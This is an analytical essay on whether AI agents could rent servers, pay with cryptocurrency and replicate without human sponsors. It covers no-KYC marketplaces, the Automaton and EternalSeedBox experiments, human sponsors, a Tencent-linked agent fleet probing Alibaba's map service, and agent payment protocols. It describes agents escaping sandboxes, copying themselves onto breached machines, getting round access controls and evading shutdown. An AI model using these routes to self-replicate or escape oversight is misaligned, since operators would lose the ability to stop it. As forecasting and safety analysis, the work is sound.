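Bitcoin's price can fall sharply between rent payments, so an agent with bills in dollars might prefer stablecoins, tokens that an issuer keeps worth a dollar each. However, Circle and Tether, which issue the two best-known stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). Its 25 authors come from universities and cryptocurrency companies, and most are affiliated with the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and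 Contracts (IC3), a research group.

To freeze an agent's money, the issuer has to know the agent's address, which the public ledger can help it find. Akash's blockchain records every lease with the data centre's address and a number tied to the customer's account. Someone who identifies one of an agent's leases can look up the others on that account and contact the data centres. Transfers between copies of an agent also link their wallets. An agent may therefore be easier to trace here than at an ordinary host, whose customer records are private. However, tracing an unsponsored agent leads only to a wallet address, because there is no person behind it to arrest.

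Identity checks return where people convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money or back. US guidance from 2013 treats companies that exchange cryptocurrency as money transmitters, but not people who only use it. Allen and colleagues explain that financial regulation has therefore mostly applied at these conversion points. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and rents GPUs with it never reaches them. But most people and companies pay for work in ordinary money, so the agent needs a customer or an intermediary willing to convert that money to cryptocurrency.

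### What three services ask for

What "no identity" means varies between two other services, SporeStack and Conway Cloud. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) describe SporeStack, which sells servers for Bitcoin. In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, Christopher (2026) reports that Conway Cloud, which sells servers and access to AI models for stablecoins, requires no account, KYC check or human registration.

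| Service | What the customer needs | What it rents out | Who could cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | A wallet with at least 5 ACT, or a payment card | Ordinary machines and GPUs | The data centre |
| SporeStack | Bitcoin | Linux servers; one with 400 gigabytes of storage costs about €98 for 30 days | SporeStack or the server's supplier |
| Conway Cloud | A wallet with stablecoins | Linux servers and access to hosted models | Conway Cloud or a model company |

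A scaffold-only agent could use any of the three, but an agent carrying large weights needs the GPUs. Other networks, such as Theta and io.net, also rent out GPUs. In late 2025, Theta advertised savings of 50–70% on GPUs including the H100, and Akash reported average savings of 70–85% compared with AWS. Both figures come from the sellers. Allen and colleagues warn that hourly GPU prices can be misleading because machines on these networks usually communicate over the public internet, so a job spread over several of them may take much longer.

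The supply of large machines also seems limited. Akash lists "resources unavailable" among the reasons an order may get no bids. DEXTools' *What Is Akash Network?* says 7,200 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs would bring Akash into competition with second-tier cloud companies, which implies that Akash is smaller than those companies without the GPUs. If few sellers offer large machines, an agent would also have few places to hide, because investigators could contact every seller.

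### Do agents already have everything they need?

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the technical parts of a self-supporting agent already exist. They list wallets, cloud services and model providers that accept cryptocurrency, and software that can install itself on a new server. They also think that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common such agents are but couldn't prevent them altogether. Wijk took a similar position in the 2024 debate. The existence of permissionless marketplaces supports this view, since an agent needs only one seller that doesn't ask for identity.

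The argument is less conclusive about whether such an agent could last. In Qu and colleagues' roadmap, an agent must first cover its own costs, then copy itself faster than others shut the copies down, and finally adapt as its opponents change their methods. They concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions.

Allen and colleagues are more cautious about what agents can do now, but worry about the same outcome. They call agents that nobody can shut down "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", and say these might have their own wallets and social media accounts. Someone might release such an agent on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its sandbox and copy itself. The operator of an ordinary platform can suspend an agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a decentralised network has no operator with that power. They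 leave open how anyone would detect and stop such an agent on a decentralised network.

The survey says that replicating onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach" for current models. It bases this on RepliBench, where models struggled with identity checks in particular. But agents can avoid those checks by using markets without them, and Palisade's agents have since installed working copies on machines they broke into. Limits on agents' ability to copy themselves are therefore no longer a good reason for reassurance, though limits on their ability to pay might be.

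The survey's proposed safeguards include spending caps, limits on how often an agent can make payments, and circuit breakers that suspend an agent when its spending looks abnormal. These would help owners control their own agents, but an unsponsored agent could create a wallet without them unless the marketplaces or currency issuers imposed them on everyone.

### A program that rents its own servers

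Dogariu and Pouwelse combined many of these parts in EternalSeedBox, a program that contains no language model. Each copy runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every 12 hours, fixed rules determine whether it extends its lease or pays for a new server and installs a copy there. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its remaining money to the richest other copy it can find.

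The program ran against a private Bitcoin network and a simulated version of SporeStack. In the first test, the first server started with €10,000 and no copy earned anything. The population reached 33 within 25 simulated days. The first server expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. Without income, copying made the money run out sooner, since €10,000 would have kept a single server running for more than eight years at €98 for 30 days.

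In the second test, the researchers supplied an income of ten times the rent, though the simulated network lost about half of the payments. The population mostly stayed between 40 and 80 servers for 510 simulated days. The researchers stopped the income whenever the population reached 60, because their computer couldn't run many more servers. The test is good evidence that fairly simple software can manage the renting, paying and copying. It doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the service, and Dogariu and Pouwelse call this question the main open problem.

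Dogariu and Pouwelse also tested a version of Segerie's worry that the copies best at surviving would take over. Each copy inherited a level of caution, which determined how much rent it kept in reserve before copying itself and changed slightly at random with each generation. The less cautious copies reproduced about 50% faster while income lasted, and the more cautious ones survived no better after it stopped. The researchers conclude that selection favoured low caution, but the evidence is mixed, since by day 450 the most cautious group made up 43% of the population and the least cautious 40%.

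The servers also shared a weakness with botnets. Each one checked the same online code repository every minute and installed whatever it found there, so whoever controlled the repository could have shut them all down.

### Automaton, the agent that was to earn its own existence

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source scaffold that he presented as the first AI able to earn its own existence and replicate without a human. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes an agent that generates a wallet on its first run and uses it to sign in to Conway Cloud. The agent then looks for ways to earn money. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. It stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a "child" on that server.

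Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*, reports that the project had more than 18,000 registered agents within days. It is unclear how many did useful work.

Much of the money came from people, although Automaton's agents may not have needed bank accounts themselves. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen said he had maxed out his personal credit cards and was loading $1,000 of server credits at a time, which the agents used up within minutes. Shared among 18,000 agents, $1,000 is less than six cents each. An agent's creator can also top up its balance with a command in the software.

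Speculators were another possible source of money. Nancy reports that fans of the project launched a CONWAY token that briefly reached a market value of more than $11 million, and that its promoters said part of the trading fees would go to Wen. That figure does not measure income, and the price soon fell sharply.

Wen gave no total for what the agents earned. He was vague about which methods worked, saying that agents with a profitable strategy had no reason to reveal it. That may be true, but his claim can't be checked without those details.

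Tiphis attributes the unverified post *Surviving as an AI Agent* to an Automaton-style agent called Fortune Cat. The agent had reportedly run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, had $7.61 in credits left, and had started 371 child agents, none of which were still running. The post recommends writing articles for tips as the main source of income and ends with a request for a tip, but it doesn't include the agent's earnings.

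Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the idea. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his view that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world. He also said that such agents are hardly sovereign, because they rely on models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Conway Cloud is another central point of failure. Christopher, who thinks the experiment is worthwhile in controlled settings, wrote that nobody had yet verified whether the service could operate at a meaningful scale.

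### What an agent would have to earn

Qu and colleagues define break-even as the point where an agent's expected income covers the cost of its model, tools, server, transaction fees and failed attempts. The model and server costs are fairly easy to estimate.

The table uses the H100 prices from the earlier sections, $2.50 to $4 an hour. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one can hold Qwen3.6-27B, and two can hold Qwen3.5-122B, which takes up 119 gigabytes. Allen and colleagues say 16 H100s can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. For the scaffold-only agent, Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour to run the model MiniMax M2.5. The agent's server costs about €3 a day at SporeStack's price.

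| Model | Hardware the agent rents | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, hosted by a company | A small server | About $24 for the model and €3 for the server |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 H100 | $60–96 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | $120–192 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 H100s | $960–1,536 |

Running independently of model companies is expensive for an AI agent because a company that hosts a model can share each GPU among many customers, while an agent with its own weights pays for the whole machine even when idle. It could spread the cost by running several agents on the same hardware, but all of them would need work to do.

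A scaffold-only agent can also save money by staying idle. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, commissioned an article from an agent on iLands, a platform whose agents look for paid work to cover their running costs. By the agent's account, a day costs it a few hundred to a few thousand credits, and a dollar buys about 1,000 credits. At 300 to 3,000 credits a day, $8 would last about three days to nearly four weeks. Bronsdon paid through an ordinary card link and didn't need cryptocurrency.

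Keeping an agent running may therefore cost only a few dollars a day, which it could plausibly earn. But Bronsdon paid partly out of curiosity about an AI's account of its own life, and the market for such articles is probably small. Qu and colleagues mention another agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its creator. That is about $29 a day, roughly the cost of the first row in the table and less than half of the lowest GPU rent. They also cite Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own wallet that a BBC headline called a "crypto millionaire". But they note that most agents of this kind rely on issuing meme coins, tokens whose price depends mainly on attention, and few agents can count on attracting it.

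More ordinary work would be a steadier source of income if the agent does it well enough. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. At that rate, each paid job has to cover 40 attempts. If an attempt takes a day and model use costs $24, a finished job must pay $960 just to cover the model. At a 50% success rate, it would need to pay only $48. Today's models are much stronger than those in the test, so the true figure is probably closer to $48, at least for programming.

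Competition could still keep an agent's profit margin thin. A permissionless marketplace removes most of the cost of replacing banned accounts, but legitimate companies can still use better models, share their GPUs more efficiently, and accept bank transfers from customers. An agent could avoid this competition by committing fraud, but it would then have to get past payment fraud controls.

The size of the margin matters even more for growth than for survival. Suppose an agent running Qwen3.5-122B pays $150 a day in rent and gives each new copy a week's rent, $1,050. If it earns $165 a day, it needs 70 days to save for one copy. If it earns $300, it needs only seven. The population grows only if copies last longer, on average, than it takes to save for a new one. A marketplace that doesn't require identification can make it much easier for copies to last that long, since each can keep its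 machine for as long as it pays, but the agent still has to find customers who will pay it more than the machine costs.

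## Agents with a human sponsor and agents without one

An agent that rents from a permissionless marketplace still has to find customers. A human sponsor can spare it that search and most identity checks. A know-your-customer check tests whether someone will take responsibility for an account, not who operates it. An agent that signs up with its owner's passport, card and phone number passes for the same reason the owner would, so its chance of getting an account depends more on its sponsor than on its own skill.

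AISI allowed for human sponsors when it concluded that models would face "significant barriers accessing traditional financial systems without human enablers". An agent with a willing owner would not need the forged ID that those models failed to produce.

### Five degrees of backing

| Who is behind the agent | Example | Checks that still bind | Whom an authority could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner who pays and supervises | Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose creator managed its wallet | Quotas, abuse monitoring, the owner's budget and judgement | The owner |
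| An owner who releases the agent and stops watching | An Automaton agent left running on its creator's credits | Quotas, abuse monitoring, the limit on the owner's card | The owner, who may not know what the agent has done |
| A person the agent hires or deceives | The TaskRabbit worker who helped GPT-4 | Quotas, the helper's suspicion, any check that needs the helper a second time | The helper, who may not know who the customer was |
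| A stolen identity | The stolen cloud and AI accounts described earlier | Quotas, live-camera checks, the victim's complaint | The victim, who did nothing wrong |
| No human at all | Hypothetical: an agent that earns cryptocurrency and rents from a permissionless marketplace | Every check that needs a legal identity, and the need to earn | Only the companies that rent it machines or can freeze its money |

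A stolen identity may get an agent through sign-up as easily as it would get its owner through, but it usually stops working once the victim sees the bill. A willing helper's identity can last for years, as Christina Chapman's help did for the North Korean workers. Hosts apply quotas to honest newcomers too, so quotas appear in almost every row. A sponsor therefore solves most of the access problem for a small scaffold-only agent, but only part of it for an agent that needs eight GPUs.

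Agents can move between the rows. If Alice forgets about the copy she asked for, it keeps running and the bills still go to her card, so the cloud company sees no difference. Deceived helpers such as the TaskRabbit worker don't count as human sponsors, because a sponsor has to know what they are supporting.

### Truth Terminal and the people who held its money

Truth Terminal is probably the best-known AI with a fortune. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) describes its creator, Andy Ayrey, as a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand. He built it on an open-weight Llama model and gave it limited freedom to post on X, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

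Truth Terminal's money came from people who liked its posts. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin, with no conditions. The bot later promoted GOAT, a meme coin that its posts had inspired but it hadn't created. IQ.wiki reports that the bot's 1.93 million GOAT tokens were worth more than $832,000 during the coin's rise. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* gives a later figure of about $37.5 million for the whole wallet.

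At $150 a day, the rent used earlier for Qwen3.5-122B, Andreessen's gift would have paid to run one copy for 11 months. The later fortune would have paid for about 685 copies for a year, if anyone could have sold the tokens at their market price. But the bot couldn't spend any of it without a person. Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto* reports that Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, offered the bot its own wallet for this reason in October 2024. All Global News describes a stricter arrangement, in which both Ayrey and a council must approve each withdrawal. The arrangement may have changed over time, but people make the decision in both versions.

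The case shows that some people will give an agent a lot of money and ask for nothing back, but it is poor evidence that agents in general can support themselves.

Ayrey also planned a non-profit that would spend the money on goals the bot had stated, such as reforestation. A bank checking it would presumably find real directors, although a program had chosen its purposes. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes a 40-year-old warning by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen that a company could lose all its humans without anyone noticing, because the paperwork would look the same. Identity checks on companies rely heavily on paperwork, so they may confirm that a responsible person exists without showing whether that person decides anything.

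### Services through which agents hire people

GPT-4 found its worker on a site meant for human customers. In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, where agents can post tasks and pay people in cryptocurrency. The site presents the employer as "software acting on its own instructions", according to HCAMag's *AI’s latest side hustle*, but a JURIST commentary, whose author signed up as a worker, says the agent usually works for a company or a developer. If so, most of these agents already have a sponsor and use the site only to hire labor.

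On RentAHuman, workers are much easier to find than jobs. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports 70 agents and more than 70,000 registered people, although only 83 profiles were visible. A $40 job collecting a parcel drew 30 applicants but remained unfinished. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. According to Liteplo's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the platform had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, which is four cents per user a month. The platform has since claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups.

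Someone who collects a parcel for an agent gives it only their time. To help it past an identity check, they would have to open an account in their own name, and these figures don't show how many people would agree to that. Paying for the use of someone's identity is also risky for the agent. The bank regards the money in the account as the helper's, so the helper can keep it. If the bank asks for another selfie six months later, the agent has to find the same person again, and they may want more money or may have worked out what they are part of.

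### The fleet that tried to read Alibaba's maps

Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, a large group of misbehaving agents tried thousands of times to get information from Alibaba's map service, Amap. Their questions were harmless, such as which entrance to a zoo most people navigate to. Alibaba, which news reports linked to the agents that October, was their target. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, call the group a fleet because they found no evidence that the agents were coordinating.

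The traces led to Alibaba's rival Tencent. One agent named a Tencent sandbox as its environment, and 钛媒体's *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了* reports that all 17 of the agents' inboxes that the researchers examined came from Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong. The servers alone don't show who ran the agents, since Tencent Cloud's customers can run agents too. Tencent answered most of that question on 16 October, when it said that the agents were part of an evaluation of third-party models and that its own Hunyuan models were not the source, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). According to 韦 (2026), in *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？*, the researchers' report also cites a Tencent insider who said that a Tencent team ran the evaluation.

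None of these accounts says who paid. Tencent presumably paid for the computers, because the agents ran in its own sandbox. It is unknown whether Tencent also paid the models' developers, since neither Tencent nor the researchers have identified the models. Some agents said they were Claude, but Eicher and colleagues think this was probably wrong.

The fleet belongs somewhere between the first two rows of the table. It had a rich owner, so it didn't need to pass an identity check to get computing power, but the owner didn't supervise it closely enough to prevent what it did. Tencent's backing also did little to get it past Amap's defences against automated access. Most of the 2,818 attempts the researchers recorded failed. In a sample of 2,372, 45% ended at a login screen or a page without data and 24% at a blank page. 钛媒体 points out that an ordinary user could have read the answer straight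 off the map, so an employee with a browser could have found it.

The agents turned to strangers for that help. Eicher and colleagues added text to their website, invisible to human readers, advertising a free data lookup service. The first agent wrote on 7 October, and the researchers found ten messages the next morning. The agents were polite, and at least one thanked the service twice. They mostly refused to run commands for the researchers, but the agent that named Tencent's sandbox did so in one of these conversations.

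### Whether one willing person is enough

An agent can be turned away by almost everyone and still find a sponsor. This is the basis of the argument that sponsorship makes identity checks nearly irrelevant, and the retry formula applies to it with people in place of attempts. Suppose that each of the 776,000 people who reportedly signed up to RentAHuman has an independent chance of one in 100,000 of knowingly lending an agent an account. The chance that at least one of them would is

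1 − 0.99999^776,000 ≈ 99.96%.

With only the 83 visible profiles, the chance is less than 0.1%, so the chance on any one website depends on how many of its users are real. But there are many more potential sponsors elsewhere, and some will look for agents themselves. Sigil Wen ran up credit card debt for Automaton's agents without any of them having to persuade him.

I find no good answer to this argument where a single small agent is concerned.

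A population of copies is harder to sponsor than a single copy, because each sponsor has one name and a limited budget. By the earlier figures, a scaffold-only copy costs a little over $800 a month. Someone willing to lose $1,000 a month can therefore support only one copy that earns nothing, and a thousand such copies would need a thousand such sponsors. Copies that cover their own costs need only the sponsor's name, but hosts limit the resources available under each name. At AWS's default limit of five standard vCPUs, a new account can run at most five copies in the region if each uses one vCPU.

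These limits are tighter for an agent that carries large weights. Eight H100s cost at least $14,400 a month, more than most individuals could spare. A company like Tencent could easily pay, and it doesn't need a quota from another host. But such companies are few and have a lot to lose. Tencent responded publicly two days after Eicher and colleagues published their full report.

Police can also find sponsors, because an identity check that lets a sponsored agent in leaves a real name in the host's records. A helper can be sentenced to prison, as Chapman was, and the 911 S5 botnet is not known to have returned since police arrested its alleged administrator. Policing works less well against a sponsor in a country that won't cooperate, and an arrest may come too late. It can stop every copy if they all run on the sponsor's accounts, but copies that already have their own wallets and customers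 may carry on.

A sponsor may also switch the agent off, as OpenAI apparently did with the agents on the German wiki. A sponsor might do this out of embarrassment, lack of money or loss of interest. Someone who wants the agent to survive could give up the power to switch it off, so that power protects mainly against agents with careless sponsors.

Looking for a sponsor is risky for the agent too. The fleet's agents sent their questions to a service that investigators secretly ran, and one agent revealed its own location. Police could pose as willing sponsors in the same way. An agent might learn to distrust such offers, but it would then turn down some genuine ones.

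The argument that one willing person is enough is convincing for a first copy but much less so for thousands of copies. A large population needs many sponsors, a single very rich one, or enough income of its own to operate without a sponsor.

### Two events with different dates

A forecast of AI replication should specify whether the agent has a human sponsor. Replication with a sponsor has already happened on a small scale in tests. Palisade's chain of copies crossed four countries on machines that the researchers had rented for it. Strictly, this wasn't autonomous replication, because people supplied the machines. Without a sponsor, an agent must also find a seller that doesn't ask for identification, and it must earn enough to keep paying. Qu and colleagues found little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long.

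A thousand copies of an agent with a human sponsor could be running years before a thousand copies of an agent without one. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give a 90% chance that a thousand sponsored copies will be running by some date and a 10% chance that a thousand unsponsored ones will. Better technical skills bring both dates closer. Stricter identity checks mostly delay the unsponsored date, while a new source of anonymous income would mostly bring it forward.

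Some apparent disagreements come from mixing agents that have a human sponsor with agents that don't. AISI's 2025 conclusion about banks applies only to agents without human help. The Rogue Replication Timeline's figure of a million rogue AIs by April 2027 includes many with human help, so it doesn't directly contradict AISI's conclusion. In the 2024 debate, Wijk's doubts about keeping agents away from GPUs also concerned agents with money and some human help.

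Many agents will start with a sponsor and later lose it, so a forecast also needs a rule for them. One option is to count days from the last human contribution, for example by asking whether 100 copies will still be running 90 days after anyone last knowingly gave them money, accounts or an identity.

Even a clear forecast of unsponsored replication may be hard to settle. Tencent acknowledged its fleet 12 days after the researchers' first report, and until then outsiders had only technical traces and a Tencent insider's word as evidence. The agents' own accounts were unreliable, since the agents disagreed about whether they were taking a test or helping a user. Failing to find an agent's owner doesn't prove that it has none, so a forecast should specify what would count as evidence that an agent has no sponsor.

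## Payment and identity systems built for agents, and new rules on verification

A person who wanted an agent to buy something used to have to give it a card number or fill in the sign-up form for it. Since 2025, payment and cloud companies have built formal ways for people to let agents pay and open accounts. These systems might weaken identity and payment checks, since a checkout that accepts honest agents may also accept one that no person supports, but they might also strengthen the checks by recording which person each agent is acting for.

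### Paying by card through an agent

Visa illustrates its system with a cardholder named Julie, who wants her agent to buy shoes. Julie first registers her card. Her bank confirms that she is the cardholder, and she creates a passkey, a secret key that stays on her device. Visa then issues a token, a substitute card number that works only for this agent. Once Julie has chosen the shoes, the agent asks her to approve the purchase with her passkey. It then collects payment details valid only for that shop and amount, and enters them at the checkout.

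In Visa's payment system for AI agents, the strictest check comes at registration. According to PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*, the payment token works only for one person, on one card, in one app, on one device. A fingerprint or face check at purchase is optional, so the cardholder doesn't have to be present every time.

Visa also requires the company behind the agent to join a register of agents and supply its legal name, along with either a tax number or proof that a bank already handles its card sales. The company must then pass a test stage and a certification stage, and connecting to the test system alone takes about ten business days. A start-up can avoid some of this by working through a larger company that already has access and will manage its registration. An unsponsored agent would fail on two counts, because it has no bank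 that knows it and no company behind it. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* reports that Mastercard's framework also relies on tokens, authenticated agents and explicit permission.

### Permission signed in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses how to prove that a user agreed to a purchase. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows an agent to pay while the user is absent.

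Suppose a user wants concert tickets that go on sale overnight. The agent drafts a mandate, a statement of what it may buy and within what limits. The user reads the mandate on a screen controlled by ordinary code, not a language model, and signs it with a cryptographic key. The mandate includes the agent's key, so no other agent can use it, and AP2 recommends making it expire as soon as the task allows. The user doesn't need to be present when the tickets go on sale. The seller signs a description of the order, and the agent signs its acceptance and sends it with the user's mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details. That company compares the order with the user's limits before releasing anything. The seller makes a similar comparison, and both keep records they can use in a dispute.

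AP2's *Flow Examples* describes one way around the user's signature, a "Trusted Agent Provider model" in which the company that runs the agent signs instead. The seller then has only that company's word that the user agreed. The model's safety depends on which companies sellers trust, and one careless company among them could let in agents that the others would refuse.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) lets people buy things inside a conversation. If a user asks ChatGPT for a lamp, for example, ChatGPT opens a checkout session with the shop, fills the cart and passes on a payment token in place of the card number. The shop's payment processor then charges the token. Stripe also lists a way for buyers to let an agent act on their existing account with a business. According to ACP's website, any agent can start a checkout, but the business decides whether to accept each agent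 or transaction. The identity check happens earlier, when the user gets a card and adds it to an account.

### Paying without an account

The fourth system, x402, doesn't require an account. It is named after an old, rarely used web error code, 402, which means "payment required". According to Coinbase's *How it works*, an agent first requests something, such as a page of data, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment from its cryptocurrency wallet and repeats the request. The server asks a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain transaction, to confirm that the payment is valid. The server then does the work, has the facilitator transfer the money, and delivers the result.

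None of the nine steps identifies the buyer. Cloudflare, which sells hosting and protects websites, tells developers that buyers "need only a crypto wallet". Buyers also need money in the wallet, which Coinbase calls "the honest limit of it". Coinbase screens each payment against US sanctions lists and for signs of illicit funds, and rejects those that fail. But it screens addresses, and an agent can create a new address for free. Anyone can also run a facilitator, so a seller who wants to avoid Coinbase's screening can use another facilitator or none.

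| System | Verified person needed at set-up | Person needed at each purchase | Who can refuse the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Yes, and a registered company | Optional | The bank, Visa or the seller |
| AP2 | A user, or a trusted company signing for one | No, if the user signed a mandate in advance | The holder of the payment details, the seller or its processor |
| ACP | Normally, through the user's card | Normally, since the user is in the conversation | The seller or its processor |
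| x402 | No | No | The seller, the facilitator or the currency's issuer |

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) found that 99.6% of the money moving through x402 was in USDC, a stablecoin that the American company Circle issues and can freeze. An agent that used x402 for everything would avoid banks and sign-up pages, but Circle could notice the agent and freeze its USDC.

x402 could also change what a ban means. A model company that sells through accounts can close one and refuse the same card later. If it sold single answers for a few cents each to any wallet, it would have no account to close, and a scaffold-only agent that lost one wallet's access could carry on from another within seconds. Developers already use x402 to let agents pay for help from more capable models, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*.

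### How much agents spend

Grigera Naón reports figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company. Base, the blockchain where most x402 payments take place, had handled only about 1,500 of them by the middle of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the running total had passed 138 million. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. New wallets have also started spending much sooner. In late 2025, the median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment was 73 days, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was only 18 minutes.

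The number of payments is a poor measure of agent activity, because faking a payment costs almost nothing. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million payments on Base over the 280 days to June 2026. In 21% of them, the money went back to the payer or circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets that appeared to be linked, for example because the same source had funded them. Repeating all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in network fees, which facilitators, not payers, would cover.

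Other researchers have measured the system over different periods and on different blockchains. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers a single month, and in *Agentic payments from the ground up*, Visa gives totals that it has adjusted. Visa also has early figures for the Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from Stripe and the payments company Tempo.

| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value |
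|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | x402 on three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Jin and colleagues | x402 on Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,000 |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Visa | Machine Payments Protocol, first few weeks from March 2026 | 115,000 | $25,000 |

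Hodge, who works at the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, tried to isolate payments made by agents. He removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Of that, 0.6% to 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. His test treats a wallet that always pays the same price as a simple script, so it would miss an agent that keeps using one service. He estimates that agents spend only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. That would cover six to 13 scaffold-only copies at a little over $800 a month each.

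Chainalysis's head of research expects exponential growth, but the monthly figures are less impressive than the running total, which can only rise. Payments averaged about 390,000 a day in the month that Jin and colleagues studied, compared with 490,000 a day in the period that Ling and colleagues studied. Their methods differ, so the fall may not be real, but the figures don't show explosive growth. Hodge found that the number of agents peaked in mid-2026 and then fell.

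x402 makes it easy for an agent to accept money without a bank, but so far sellers have earned little. Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 sellers and only 16,892 buyers. The average seller took in $7.58 in 30 days, or 25 cents a day, about a hundredth of what a scaffold-only copy costs to run. Typical sellers probably earn even less, because a few addresses receive nearly all the money. Ling and colleagues matched the main public catalogue of x402 services to 811 recipient addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment. The median lifetime income of those 624 was $3.96.

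Card purchases leave no public ledger, so outsiders can't count agents' spending there in the same way. It could easily be much larger.

### Opening a cloud account through Stripe

Hosts require more than payment. In April 2026, Cloudflare began letting agents open accounts, buy domain names and put websites online, using a protocol it designed with the payment company Stripe (Cloudflare, 2026).

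The user first signs in to Stripe. The agent looks through a catalogue of services and picks one from Cloudflare. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and if the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and sends back the credentials. Stripe also supplies a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms of service and, if the Stripe account has no payment method, add one. Cloudflare says that no other steps require a person.

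Stripe says its catalogue also includes the database company Neon, the analytics company PostHog and the video company HeyGen. These services would suit a scaffold-only agent better than one that needs GPUs. So would Stripe's default spending limit of $100 a month with each provider. That is about the price of the small SporeStack server described earlier, but it would rent eight H100s for only three to five hours. The user can raise the limit.

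Cloudflare's description of the process doesn't mention a passport or a selfie. Stripe seems to vouch for a signed-in user with an email address and a working payment method, which is roughly what AWS asks of a new customer. So the proof of identity is about as strong as before, but a customer now provides it once and many companies rely on it.

When hosts share a gatekeeper, the risk changes even if the average number of accounts an agent gets does not. In the earlier example, an agent with a 5% chance at each of ten independent hosts had a 40% chance of getting at least one account, and would get half an account on average. If all ten hosts rely on Stripe and the agent has a 5% chance of getting past it, the average is still half an account, but the agent has a 95% chance of getting none and a 5% chance of getting all ten. A shared gatekeeper therefore makes it harder to get a first account,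 which is what matters for a single agent that can't easily retry. It also makes a stolen Stripe login more valuable than a stolen login for any one host.

Cloudflare says any platform with signed-in users can play the same gatekeeping role as Stripe, and invites such platforms to get in touch. A platform that requires only an email address to sign up would give Cloudflare much weaker assurance of a user's identity. Cloudflare can refuse to work with such a platform, so its choice of partners is now one of its identity checks.

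### Signatures, registers and proof of being human

Some new systems use cryptographic signatures to verify agents. Under the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa introduced in October 2025, an approved agent signs each request it sends to a shop. The shop uses the agent's public key to confirm that the request is genuine and unaltered, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, uses the same kind of signature for bots in general.

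A signature can distinguish one bot from another, but it doesn't reveal who owns the bot unless someone has checked. Visa checks by requiring the company behind an agent to identify itself before the agent can take part. Public blockchain registers have no such check. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agent identities on one such system, ERC-8004, by August 2026. Registration is voluntary, and Hodge notes that nobody verifies the owners' claims. Many of the identities may also be idle, since the blockchain that holds 62% of them had one piece of feedback for every 20 identities. A rogue agent could register as easily as any other, even though these registers are often described as a way to "know your agent".

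Signatures also can't stop an agent that doesn't sign. It can still pose as a person with a browser when it visits a shop, as the agents in AISI's July incident did on GitHub. The shop then has to spot it by its behaviour or with a CAPTCHA, and agents are getting better at solving CAPTCHAs.

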